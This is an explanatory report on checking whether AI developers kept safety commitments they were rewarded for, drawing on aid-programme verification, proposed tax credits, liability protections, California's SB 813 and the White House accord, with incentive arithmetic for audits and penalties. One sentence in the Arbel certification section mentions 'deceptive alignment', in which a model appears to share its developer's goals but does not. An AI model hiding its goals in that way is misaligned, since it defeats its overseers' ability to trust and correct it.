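# Verifying after the fact that an AI developer kept commitments it was paid or rewarded for

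## What does it mean to check a paid-for commitment afterwards?

After-the-fact verification means examining finished work to find out whether someone kept a promise they were rewarded for. Governments often pay charities to dig wells, hospitals to adopt electronic records and manufacturers to build factories, and later try to establish whether the wells, records and factories exist. The same problem arises when a government or another funder rewards an artificial intelligence (AI) developer for safety practices such as research, testing, security, monitoring or holding back a release.

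A paid-for commitment involves a payer, who gives the reward, a recipient, who makes the commitment in return, and a verifier, who judges whether the recipient kept it. The payer is sometimes also the verifier. The reward can be money or another benefit, such as a tax credit, a contract or legal protection. A commitment here is a statement of what the recipient will do, and by when, that is specific enough for someone to find it unmet. "We will run these four tests before every release until the end of next year" meets this standard, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) similarly urged AI developers to make claims that evidence could show to be false. Developers had published many ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them.

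### From promise to consequence

The recipient makes a promise, does the work and claims to have done it. The verifier checks the claim, and the payer acts on the finding. The reward can arrive before the work or after the check.

A British aid programme shows the sequence in practice. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) hired three groups of charities to bring water, toilets and better hygiene to poor people in 12 countries, initially aiming to reach 4.9 million. It separately hired e-Pact, a consortium of consultants, to verify the charities' claims. *The Verification Cycle* (2020), by e-Pact, describes nine steps that the parties repeated, often every three months. The charities sent in their evidence. e-Pact looked for gaps and duplicates, asked questions, and reported how much of each claim it could confirm. At least a week later all the parties met, the charity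 could contest the findings, and DFID decided whether to pay in full, make a deduction, or hold money back until more evidence came in. e-Pact did not usually recommend a payment, so that the sums at stake would not influence its findings.

DFID paid the charities nothing until after verification, according to e-Pact's *DFID Payment by Results Guidance Note* (2020). This is easy for the payer, who only has to withhold the money if the work falls short. But the recipient has to fund the work upfront and bear the loss if it fails the check, which rules out some recipients and strains others. *Getting Results* (2016), a note from GPRBA, a World Bank partnership that funds basic services, describes an education project in Vietnam where providers struggled to pre-finance their work. More frequent checks helped because providers were paid sooner.

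If the payer pays before the work, a recipient without spare cash can start at once, but if the work fails, the payer has to get the money back. This is called a clawback, and it requires a contract that allows it, a recipient that can still repay, and proof strong enough to survive a dispute. Many payers compromise by releasing part of the payment each time the recipient proves it has completed a defined step, called a milestone. The US government does this with its awards for chip factories. In some of the infrastructure projects that GPRBA describes, the provider gets one payment when a household's electricity connection works and another after several months of service. Whether any of these arrangements makes a recipient behave better depends on how likely the check is to catch a breach and how much the recipient then loses.

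### Four things a payer can pay for

A payer can tie the reward to resources spent, activities carried out, products delivered or results achieved. Evaluators call these inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. For example, a government might pay a charity to improve sanitation in a village.

If the government pays for resources spent, the verifier reads invoices, payrolls and bank statements. Accountants know how to do this, and it is fairly cheap. But a charity can spend every pound as promised without building anything. Resources also include more than money. The OECD/IsDB *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a standard vocabulary for aid evaluators, lists staff, materials, technology and information among inputs.

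The government could instead pay for activities, such as hygiene workshops. The verifier would then check attendance sheets and photographs, and perhaps talk to a few people who were supposedly there. The government would pay for a well-attended workshop even if it changed nobody's habits. According to the Center for Global Development (2015), a think tank, donors of conventional aid mostly plan a series of activities and pay when the recipient completes them, whether or not anything improves.

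Products are easier to inspect. Toilets stay where the charity built them, so a verifier can count them, compare photographs with descriptions, and visit unannounced. e-Pact did the last two. But a count doesn't show whether anyone uses the toilets. Itad's *WASH Results Programme learning series* (2020), from one of the firms in the e-Pact consortium, gives this as the reason for measuring how many people use the facilities as well as how many exist.

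In the programme's first phase DFID paid for workshops and toilets, and in the second it paid almost entirely for results such as continued use. Results were harder to check, partly because people know they ought to wash their hands with soap and so tell surveyors that they do. e-Pact warned that a campaign judged only on such answers would probably look more successful than it was, and suggested combining questions with observation. Results also have causes outside the recipient's control. If incomes rise, families may buy soap without the charity's help. In *Payment by results* (2015), the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, therefore advised paying for results mainly where the payer can attribute them to the provider, has data from before the work began, and can estimate what would have happened without it.

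The more closely a payment is tied to the result the payer wants, the less control the recipient has over that result and the harder it is to say who deserves credit for it.

### Evidence and its errors

The weakest evidence is self-attestation, the recipient's own signed statement that it met the conditions. In an audit, someone other than the recipient examines records, people and systems, as when an inspector reads a well driller's logbook. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more loosely, so that a company can audit itself, and call an audit by outsiders third-party auditing. An outcome test measures the result the work was meant to produce without examining the work itself, as when a laboratory analyses water from the new well.

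Real checks combine these approaches. The DFID programme combined self-attestation with outside checks. Most of the evidence came from the charities' own monitoring, but e-Pact first studied how each charity gathered its data, then recalculated totals and interviewed field staff. It learned little from accompanying surveyors, who were likely to follow the rules while someone watched. One charity surveyed only a few households per community and might, by accident or design, have picked the favourable end of the village, so e-Pact also checked the households' locations against satellite maps. Monitoring and verification for the original contracts cost about 3.6 percent of the implementation budget. This gives a rough order of magnitude, though nothing suggests that AI safety work would cost the same to check.

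GPRBA warns that when the recipient of the funds picks the verifier, the two may collude or apply the rules laxly.

Even an honest verifier sometimes accepts work that the recipient did not do (a false pass) or rejects work that it did (a false fail). Suppose a charity claims to have built 100 toilets but has built only 80. A verifier who visits five of the claimed sites at random has roughly a one in three chance of finding a toilet at every one and passing the claim. With 20 visits, the chance falls below 1 percent. More visits cost more, and GPRBA considers checking everything not feasible.

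Rules for close calls make either false passes or false fails more likely. When a charity narrowly missed a target, e-Pact looked for further evidence that might support a pass, but it describes no matching rule for a charity that narrowly met one. This helps honest recipients with patchy records, and I think most payers would find it reasonable in aid work, but it reduces false fails by allowing some extra false passes. A payer may want the opposite bias where a false pass means that a dangerous system reaches the public.

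### An invented $100 million deal

Imagine that a government gives an AI developer $100 million in return for three commitments, which run for two years:

- (a) The developer will give a stated share of its computing power, say 10 percent, to safety research.
- (b) It will run a set of named tests on each model before release.
- (c) It will withhold any model that fails them.

The deal and its terms are invented. It pays for a resource, an activity and a decision, but not for a result, because the result the government wants, that nothing terrible happens, may take years to judge and has many causes. Where failure could have dire consequences for public safety, the National Audit Office also expects payers to want closer control than payment by results allows.

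The computing share (a) leaves a continuous trail, because chips draw power, scheduling software logs each job, and cloud companies send bills. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon, but by allocation it means the split between training models and running them. A log that shows 1,000 chips busy for a week does not show whether the work was safety research, and someone has to decide what counts as safety research. Checking a 10 percent share also requires knowing the developer's total computing power, and the developer might leave out extra capacity it rents abroad. Brundage and colleagues found in 2020 that developers had no standard way to measure computing power, partly because projects mix different chips and levels of numerical precision and build on already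 trained models. They argued that more precise and standardised reporting would help outside auditors. For example, an auditor might notice that a company has more computing power available than it reported using on a project, and so uncover related work that it had not reported.

Testing (b) leaves separate, dated records. The verifier can count public releases to work out how many sets of results to ask for. Each set should include the raw outputs, the date and the exact version of the model. If the developer has kept that version, the verifier can run the test again. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also includes compliance with safety-testing protocols on its list, and describes "confidential computing", a chip feature that lets a developer and an evaluator run an agreed program on a private model and private tests, so that each learns only the final result. The remaining doubts are whether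 the developer tested one version and released another, or ran a test ten times and submitted only the best score.

Withholding (c) differs from the other commitments because a developer keeps it by not releasing a model. If every model passes for two years, the developer has complied in full, but the government has not learned what the developer would have done with a failing one. If a model fails and the developer shelves it, the only evidence is a bad score, perhaps some meeting minutes, and the absence of a launch. When a developer breaches the commitment, the released model is public, but the verifier can recognise the breach only by knowing that the model failed. Verifying withholding therefore depends on verifying the test results. A developer that hides one failing score and releases the model anyway has broken the commitment, but its remaining records look the same as an honest developer's.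 The parties also have to agree on what counts as a release, because a developer could use a failed model internally, offer it to a few customers, or alter it slightly and rename it.

### A kept promise and a good promise

The verifier of this deal has to find out whether the developer did what it said, not whether the three commitments were worth $100 million. A verifier who also judges their worth will end up failing honest recipients for the payer's bad drafting. The verifier should find that the developer kept all three promises even if it spent its 10 percent on research that helps nobody and ran tests so easy that no model ever fails them. But if its researchers discover halfway through that one of the named tests is misleading and replace it with a better one, they have broken commitment (b), even though they have improved safety.

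The two questions also conflict when the parties write the contract. Brundage and colleagues point out that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, but that general ones tend to matter more to society. Overall safety, for example, is much harder to establish than a score on one safety measure, so a payer who wants a clear result has a reason to ask for the score instead.

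A developer can also keep a sensible promise but do no more than it would have done without the reward. Additionality is the term for whether the recipient did more. The OECD/IsDB definition counts work that is larger, better, faster or in a different place, as well as work that would not have happened at all. If the developer in the invented deal already gave 12 percent of its computing power to safety research and would have continued to, the government paid for commitment (a) and got no extra research. The verifier could not detect this from the logs for the contract period alone, and would need to know the share from before the deal. If the government did not measure that share at the time, it has to reconstruct it later from the developer's own records.

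## What are AI developers rewarded for, and what must they show in return?

The computing share in the invented deal resembles OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to a new safety research team. Less than a year later, OpenAI had disbanded the team and both of its leaders had resigned, one of them complaining that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI received no payment for the pledge, and no one was assigned to verify it. Accounts also differ on what OpenAI promised. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's "compute budget", which would grow with the company. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, quotes it as a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date", which was a fixed amount. He puts the team's actual share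 at 1 to 2 percent.

Both sources argue that governments should reward safety work. The rewards that they and others propose range from tax credits to medals.

### Tax credits for safety research

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a tax credit that would cut an AI developer's tax bill by 25 percent of what it spends on qualifying research. To receive the credit, the developer must spend more on AI security research than it did the year before, publish its findings, and keep a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will assess and manage the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. Qualifying research covers eight areas, including data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", and such a broad list makes it harder to tell safety research from ordinary product work.

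Requiring spending to rise is meant to ensure additionality, because a developer that doesn't increase its spending gets nothing. But the rule compares the developer's spending with what it spent in the past, not with what it would have spent this year without the credit. A developer whose total budget doubles could raise its safety spending by half and qualify, even though safety's share of the budget falls.

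A developer could also collect the credit by moving spending between years. Suppose it has been spending $100 million a year on safety research and plans to continue. It gets no credit, since its spending never rises. If it instead spends $50 million this year and $150 million next year, it spends the same total but collects $37.5 million. (This assumes the credit covers all qualifying spending, as the proposal seems to intend. If it covered only the increase, the developer would still collect $25 million.) Every record would be accurate, so an auditor looking for false entries would find nothing wrong.

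Publication is easier to check, since anyone can read the papers. But the proposal lets developers redact findings for security reasons, and they could use this exception to hide embarrassing results. The verifier would need a list of the funded projects to notice that a paper was missing.

The IRS could confirm that a safety policy exists by visiting the developer's website. The policy must cover risk assessment, security, incident response and several other subjects. The proposal only requires the developer to maintain and update the policy, and does not mention following it. Americans for Responsible Innovation itself recounts that OpenAI reportedly rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model in 2024, and that an internal analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. A developer that did the same could keep the credit. The proposal does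 not mention audits or clawbacks, and presumably leaves both to ordinary tax enforcement.

In *Racing to Safety*, an article in the *SMU Law Review* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a research credit with a penalty. They estimate that developers invest tens to hundreds of times as much in more powerful systems as in safety. Under their proposal, the government would take back, or "recapture", tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety programmes. This could reach developers that an ordinary clawback would miss, because a developer can do all the research it claimed and still release a dangerous model. But someone would have to decide which developers are unsafe, which is much harder than checking whether the research took place.

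Arbel takes his model from the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, as leading AI developers do, and in his view the credit changed where they spent additional money. The comparison is weaker for verification, because a regulator decides whether a drug works before patients can buy it, while nobody makes an equivalent official judgement about AI safety research. A credit for AI would therefore depend much more on records of the work.

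Arbel accepts that the difficulty of telling safety research from general AI development is the most serious objection to these subsidies, and says his article with Eyal-Cohen designs attestation and audit mechanisms to address it. He also argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into more powerful models would be irrational, because developers already have every reason to invest in those models and exposure would hurt their reputation. This seems too optimistic, because a developer could describe work it was already doing as safety research without diverting anything, which takes little effort and is difficult to expose.

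### Rewards for buyers, suppliers and prize-winners

Arbel also proposes a tax reduction for businesses that subscribe to a certified AI service, perhaps 10 percent of what they pay for it. Developers would then seek certification to attract these customers. This would reach foreign developers too, just as American tax breaks for efficient appliances led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products.

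The certifier would examine the product, not the developer's accounts. Arbel suggests certifying that a model resists hostile inputs, has core reasoning people can interpret, has safeguards against misuse, and resists "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's goals but does not. He admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet, and would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. Inspectors have no instrument for detecting deceptive alignment that is comparable to the meter they use to measure a refrigerator's electricity use.

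Arbel's other proposed rewards are less tangible. Under an "AI Safety Charter", developers that demonstrate safety leadership would get priority in government contracts, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data. A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, on condition that they publish certain safety practices or tools. As evidence that prestige works, Arbel cites a US workplace safety scheme whose members receive a flag and have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But safer workplaces may be more likely to join, so the figure does not show how much the flag reduced injuries.

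Arbel argues that prestige is hard to game because a developer cannot consistently fake the achievement needed to top a public leaderboard. But he also reports that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with a model's general ability. A developer could therefore climb a safety leaderboard without faking anything or doing additional safety work, simply by building a more capable model.

The federal government already places at least one condition on the AI it buys, concerning political slant. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that an earlier order by President Trump restricts federal purchases of "woke" AI systems, meaning those that manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas". An agency could test for this itself by questioning the model before buying it. The model's answers would reveal little, however, about how the developer secures its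 systems or what it does with a model that fails a test.

### Protection from lawsuits

A government can also reward a developer without spending money, by protecting it from claims for damages. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. If a private body found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for that harm. A victim of fraud, for example, could sue the fraudster but not the company whose model the fraudster used. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

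Ball wants the private bodies to examine whole companies, including their research practices, internal processes and security. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, so rules tied to a particular model quickly go out of date. Arbel's certificates for AI services would have the same problem. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Since a developer might choose the most lenient one, Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

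If the IRS accepts a false claim about research, taxpayers lose money. But if a private body approves a careless developer, people who had no part in the deal may lose their chance of compensation.

California came close to offering this kind of reward. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 draft of Senate Bill 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model or application that a private body chosen by the state's Attorney General had certified. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". By May, the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

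A lawsuit is a powerful after-the-fact check because a court can order a developer to hand over documents. Immunity would have replaced the court's examination with an earlier one by the certifier. The presumption would have kept the court's examination but made it harder for the injured person to win.

Neither protection stayed in the bill. By January 2026 the trade association TechNet was complaining that the bill "lacks clear incentives", in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, but does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised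 standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Being able to mention an audit in court gives a developer some reason to commission one. But the clause refers to the audit having been performed, not to its findings, and courts will have to decide how much weight that deserves. The law sets out grounds for suspending a verification organisation, such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor documentation, but no consequence for a developer that fails an assessment. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and funding, but need not report its findings about developers.

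California's legislature has in effect dealt with verifiers first and left the reward for later, which makes some sense. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes an industry letter that calls AI auditing "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures or rules of professional conduct. The letter's signatories were opposing another auditing bill and so had an interest in stressing the problem, but the committee also concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

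### Promises to the White House

The federal government has obtained commitments from developers while offering little in exchange. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement. The commitment is unusually easy to check, because the government knows whether it received a model. But as with the tests in the invented deal, the developer could release a different version from the one it submitted.

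On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that under the accord, developers of frontier models should monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check these controls, an independent outsider should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company could pass a different audit.

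The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's main clauses, which promise the companies nothing. The companies may still hope to benefit. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, and signing may help keep stricter rules away, since Trump says AI firms should police themselves. But nobody has made either benefit depend on passing a check, so the accord does not offer a conditional reward.

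CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They set a second deadline of 31 January 2027, by which they committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), also reported the auditor deadline and described the accord as nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date.

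The hiring deadline is specific enough that someone could tell if a company missed it. But it commits the companies only to having an auditor under contract and sets no date for finishing an audit. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it nothing to examine. The auditor could also start a month before the company has settled the standards for the controls being audited. And because the auditor reports to the company's board, the government might never learn of a bad result.

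### Rewards or rules?

Arbel's case for rewarding AI developers, rather than requiring them to act, is partly political. He argues that American politicians see AI as a race against China and are reluctant to pass rules that might slow American companies, whereas a tax credit restricts nobody. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel add that a credit can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

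Events since Arbel wrote in April 2026 have weakened the political argument somewhat. According to the California Assembly committee, the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would require outside verification twice a year. Still, the White House has continued to rely on voluntary commitments.

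Arbel's better argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Developers could be rewarded for finding out what works, and courts could later adopt the best practices as the standard of reasonable care. But whoever pays the rewards needs much of the same knowledge. A government that cannot say what good safety practice is will struggle to write a commitment specific enough to check, and may instead pay for spending or paperwork because it can describe them.

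Critics can also object that these incentives reward firms for doing what they are already obliged to do. California law already makes people liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. It also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This goes further than the policy that Americans for Responsible Innovation would require, so that condition would add little for those developers. The research credit tries to meet the objection by rewarding only developers that increase their spending, and Ball's proposal tries to meet it by rewarding only those that meet a heightened standard of care.

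To enforce such a distinction, the verifier must know both what the law requires and what the developer did. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 called for a "minimum compliance standard" and a separate "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. A payer could have rewarded developers only for meeting the advanced standard. The enacted law does not contain this division.

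Under the arrangements described here, no government has yet paid a frontier developer for a safety practice and then verified that the developer carried it out, though this may have happened under a less prominent grant or contract. Without a known case, evidence about how well these checks work has to come from other fields.

| Arrangement | Reward | Commitment | Proof | Who checks | After a failure |
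|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposed) | 25% tax credit | Raise safety spending, publish findings, maintain a safety policy | Spending records, papers, the policy | Treasury and IRS | No specific penalty |
| Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (proposed) | Tax credit for safety research | Do qualifying research | Attestation and audit | Auditors | Government recaptures tax benefits from unsafe developers |
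| Arbel's customer credit (proposed) | Tax reduction for customers | Meet safety criteria | Certificate | Certifier | Presumably no credit for customers |
| Ball (proposed) | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Meet a heightened standard of care | Certificate | Private body under government supervision | Presumably no protection |
| SB 813, March 2025 draft (dropped) | Civil immunity | Obtain certification | Certificate | Private body chosen by the Attorney General | No immunity |
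| SB 813, enacted September 2026 | An audit counts as relevant evidence in court | None; audits are voluntary | Evidence that an audit took place | Independent verification organisation or other auditor | No penalty for the developer |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None stated | Submit models before release (voluntary) | The model itself | Federal government | No licensing power |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None stated | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Reports to the board committee | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | No clear penalty |

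## When does the threat of a later check make a developer keep its word?

A developer that has accepted a reward can save money by skipping the work it promised. If it cares only about money, it will do the work when it expects to lose more by skipping it than it would save. Economists have long studied similar choices in crime and insurance, and the basic reasoning can be written as one inequality.

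### The incentive condition

Let R be the reward and c the cost of doing the work. A developer that fails the check loses R and pays a penalty F, such as a fine. Let p be the chance that the verifier catches undone work and the payer acts on the finding. Let q be the chance that a developer fails the check even though it did the work.

A developer that does the work receives R, spends c, and loses R + F with probability q. On average it is left with

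R − q(R + F) − c

A developer that skips the work spends nothing, but loses R + F with probability p. On average it is left with

R − p(R + F)

Doing the work pays at least as well as skipping it if the first amount is no smaller than the second. R stands at the front of both and cancels out, which leaves

c ≤ (p − q)(R + F)

The left side is what the developer saves by cheating, and the right side is how much more it expects to lose if it cheats than if it keeps its word. The reward motivates the developer only because the developer can lose it. If p equals q, as it would if the verifier tossed a coin, the right side is zero and even an enormous penalty gives the developer no reason to do the work. The arithmetic is the same whether the payer claws R back or withholds it until after the check. ZEW, a German economic research institute, proposes results-based rewards for AI safety, which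 a payer could withhold in this way.

Developers do some safety work for commercial reasons, so c should include only the costs of work they wouldn't otherwise have done. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The supplier has a reason to invest in safety because it affects the fees it can negotiate, but it may invest too little because it doesn't capture the whole benefit. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic language and unqualified advice, not catastrophes. If a developer would have done all the promised work anyway, c is zero and it will keep its promise without any check, but the payer gets no additional work.

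The developer must also want the deal in the first place. If it gets nothing by refusing, an honest developer accepts only if

R − q(R + F) − c ≥ 0

Here a larger penalty does harm, because an honest developer has to worry about failing by mistake.

Suppose that the work in the invented $100 million deal costs $60 million, and that the check catches half of all cheats and wrongly fails 5 percent of honest developers. Without a penalty, the right side of the incentive condition is 0.45 × $100 million, or $45 million. This is less than the cost of the work, so the developer expects to make more by cheating ($50 million) than by being honest ($35 million). A penalty of $50 million raises the right side to $67.5 million, and the developer then expects to make $32.5 million if it is honest and $25 million if it cheats. The smallest penalty that makes honesty at least as profitable as cheating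 is about $33 million.

The payer may not know what the work would cost each developer. A developer that would have to spend $80 million on it would still accept the deal with the $50 million penalty and then cheat, because it expects to gain $25 million by cheating and only $12.5 million by doing the work. With a $100 million penalty, it would expect to gain nothing by cheating, so it would do the work too.

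### Checking some recipients and not others

Now suppose the payer can buy a better audit, which catches 80 percent of cheats and wrongly fails 5 percent of honest developers. If the payer audits every recipient, it needs no penalty, because the right side of the condition is 0.75 × $100 million, or $75 million, which exceeds $60 million. But if the payer saves money by auditing one recipient in five at random, p falls to 0.16 and q to 0.01. R + F must then reach $60 million divided by 0.15, which is $400 million, so the penalty must be $300 million.

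A payer that audits but doesn't follow through needs a larger penalty still.

| Check | p | q | Smallest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked, half of cheats caught | 0.5 | 0.05 | $33 million |
| Everyone audited, 80% of cheats caught | 0.8 | 0.05 | None |
| One in five audited, 80% of cheats caught | 0.16 | 0.01 | $300 million |
| The same, but the payer acts on only half of failures | 0.08 | 0.005 | $700 million |

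In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker studies how heavy penalties can replace frequent checks. He assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. Catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. If offenders care only about their average gain, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily.

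This policy has practical limits. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict offenders who face harsh punishments, in which case raising F lowers p. An official might similarly hesitate to take $300 million from a developer on the word of one auditor. A payer also can't collect more than the developer has, so threatening a start-up that has $50 million with a $300 million penalty deters it no more than threatening it with a $50 million one.

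Some evidence also favours frequent checks. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of crimes more than the size of the punishment did. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. AI developers may not, but those that do would also respond more to frequent audits than to large fines.

Honest developers also have a reason to dislike rare audits with huge penalties. A developer that spent $60 million doing the work and then failed the audit because of an error would have to return the $100 million and pay another $300 million, leaving it $360 million worse off than if it had refused the deal. The chance of this is only 1 percent, but a cautious company might still refuse.

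Inaccurate audits cause more trouble than rare ones. A penalty can deter cheating and still leave the deal worth accepting only if c ≤ R(1 − q/p), so in the example q can be at most 40 percent of p. Auditing fewer recipients reduces p and q in proportion, and a larger penalty can make up for that. But if an audit catches half of cheats and wrongly fails a quarter of honest developers, any penalty large enough to deter cheating would also make honest developers refuse the deal, unless the payer raised the reward to at least $120 million.

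The payer can also save money by choosing which claims to check. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a party whose income others can observe only through a costly audit. If the parties must fix in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best contract requires audits only for reports of low income, because those reports let someone pay less. For example, a firm that borrows money pays its lenders a fixed sum and bears the cost of an audit only if it says it cannot pay. Insurers likewise investigate only customers who claim a loss.

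A developer rewarded for safety work has a reason to say the work is finished when it isn't. If it admits that it missed the commitment, it gives up money, so the payer can usually believe the admission without an audit. Townsend shows that auditing a random selection of the suspicious reports can be better than auditing them all, because it requires fewer audits and the risk of losing everything still keeps people honest. In his model, however, audits never make mistakes, so honest people never face the heavy penalties. The audited party in the model can also hide its luck but doesn't choose whether to work.

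### What a pass tells the payer

The payer will also want to know how far to trust a pass. Suppose that 60 out of 100 recipients do the work. The check passes 57 of them (95 percent) and 16 of the 40 who don't do the work (40 percent). Of the 73 that pass, about 78 percent did the work. The payer would have guessed 60 percent without the check, so a pass is informative, but more than a fifth of the recipients that pass did not do the work.

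A pass is weaker evidence when cheating is common. If 20 recipients in 100 do the work, the same check passes 19 of them and 32 of the other 80, so only 37 percent of those that pass did the work. To interpret a pass, the payer therefore needs both the accuracy of the check and a rough estimate of how many recipients were likely to cheat, which depends on whether the incentive condition holds for them.

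If the condition holds for all 100 developers, they all do the work, and the five that fail the check are honest. A payer that realises this will be tempted to forgive them. But if developers come to expect forgiveness, p falls and they lose their reason to do the work. The payer may therefore have to commit to penalties it knows will sometimes be undeserved.

### Subsidies for developers in a race

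Developers also compete with each other, and government money meant to make them safer can help them go faster instead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. More powerful systems may be harder to make safe, so a gain in performance can undo some of the safety work.

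As a result, a subsidy for computing power can increase the risk of disaster. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. Here θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent, while α and β are the percentages by which safety and performance, respectively, rise when the computing power devoted to each rises by 1 percent. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its computing power for both purposes lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29 percent. Giving the subsidy to a single developer can also reduce safety, unless it is so large that rivals can hardly compete and the leader is free to be careful.

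Attaching conditions to the money helps. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a follow-up paper co-written by Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three options:

- a discount on computing power and other inputs, for safety research only
- a subsidy on all spending, for developers whose spending plans an outside auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold
- a penalty for developers that fail to meet the threshold.

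All three increase safety more than a subsidy that developers can use as they like. Certification and penalties can also be considerably cheaper and more effective than the discount on safety research, probably because developers can move their own money around. If a developer planned to spend $60 million on safety and the government pays half, it can do the same safety research and put the $30 million it saves into performance. A threshold set above what the developer had planned makes this harder.

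The auditor in the second option assesses how safe the developer will be once it has the subsidy. If the auditor looked only at past safety, a developer with a good record could qualify and then use the money to race. But the auditor certifies a plan, which the developer could abandon after being paid. The payer would need a later check to find out, and the incentive condition would apply to that check as well. Someone would also have to decide how much spending, and on what, makes a developer safe enough. The more effective options therefore require more of the verifier than the discount does. The discount requires only a definition of safety research and records of what the developer spent on it, though Arbel already considers that definition the most serious difficulty with such subsidies.

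Developers in a race might agree to penalties because each may prefer to be careful but fear that a careless rival will win. A penalty that applies to everyone reduces this fear, and developers may prefer a severe one if it is needed to restrain their competitors. The condition for accepting a deal does not account for this benefit.

In the incentive condition, a dollar of reward also counts the same as a dollar of penalty, but the two may have different effects in a race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) compares them in another model of such a race. Punishing unsafe developers sometimes held back innovation too much, while rewarding safe developers sped up development and kept it safe in several scenarios. Rewards cost the payer more, since it has to pay them whenever developers behave well.

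### Promises to delay a release

Safety research and testing take staff time and computing power. Withholding a finished model costs the developer whatever the model would have earned, which can be much more than the safety work costs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) reflects this by assuming that safe development is slower and more expensive than unsafe development.

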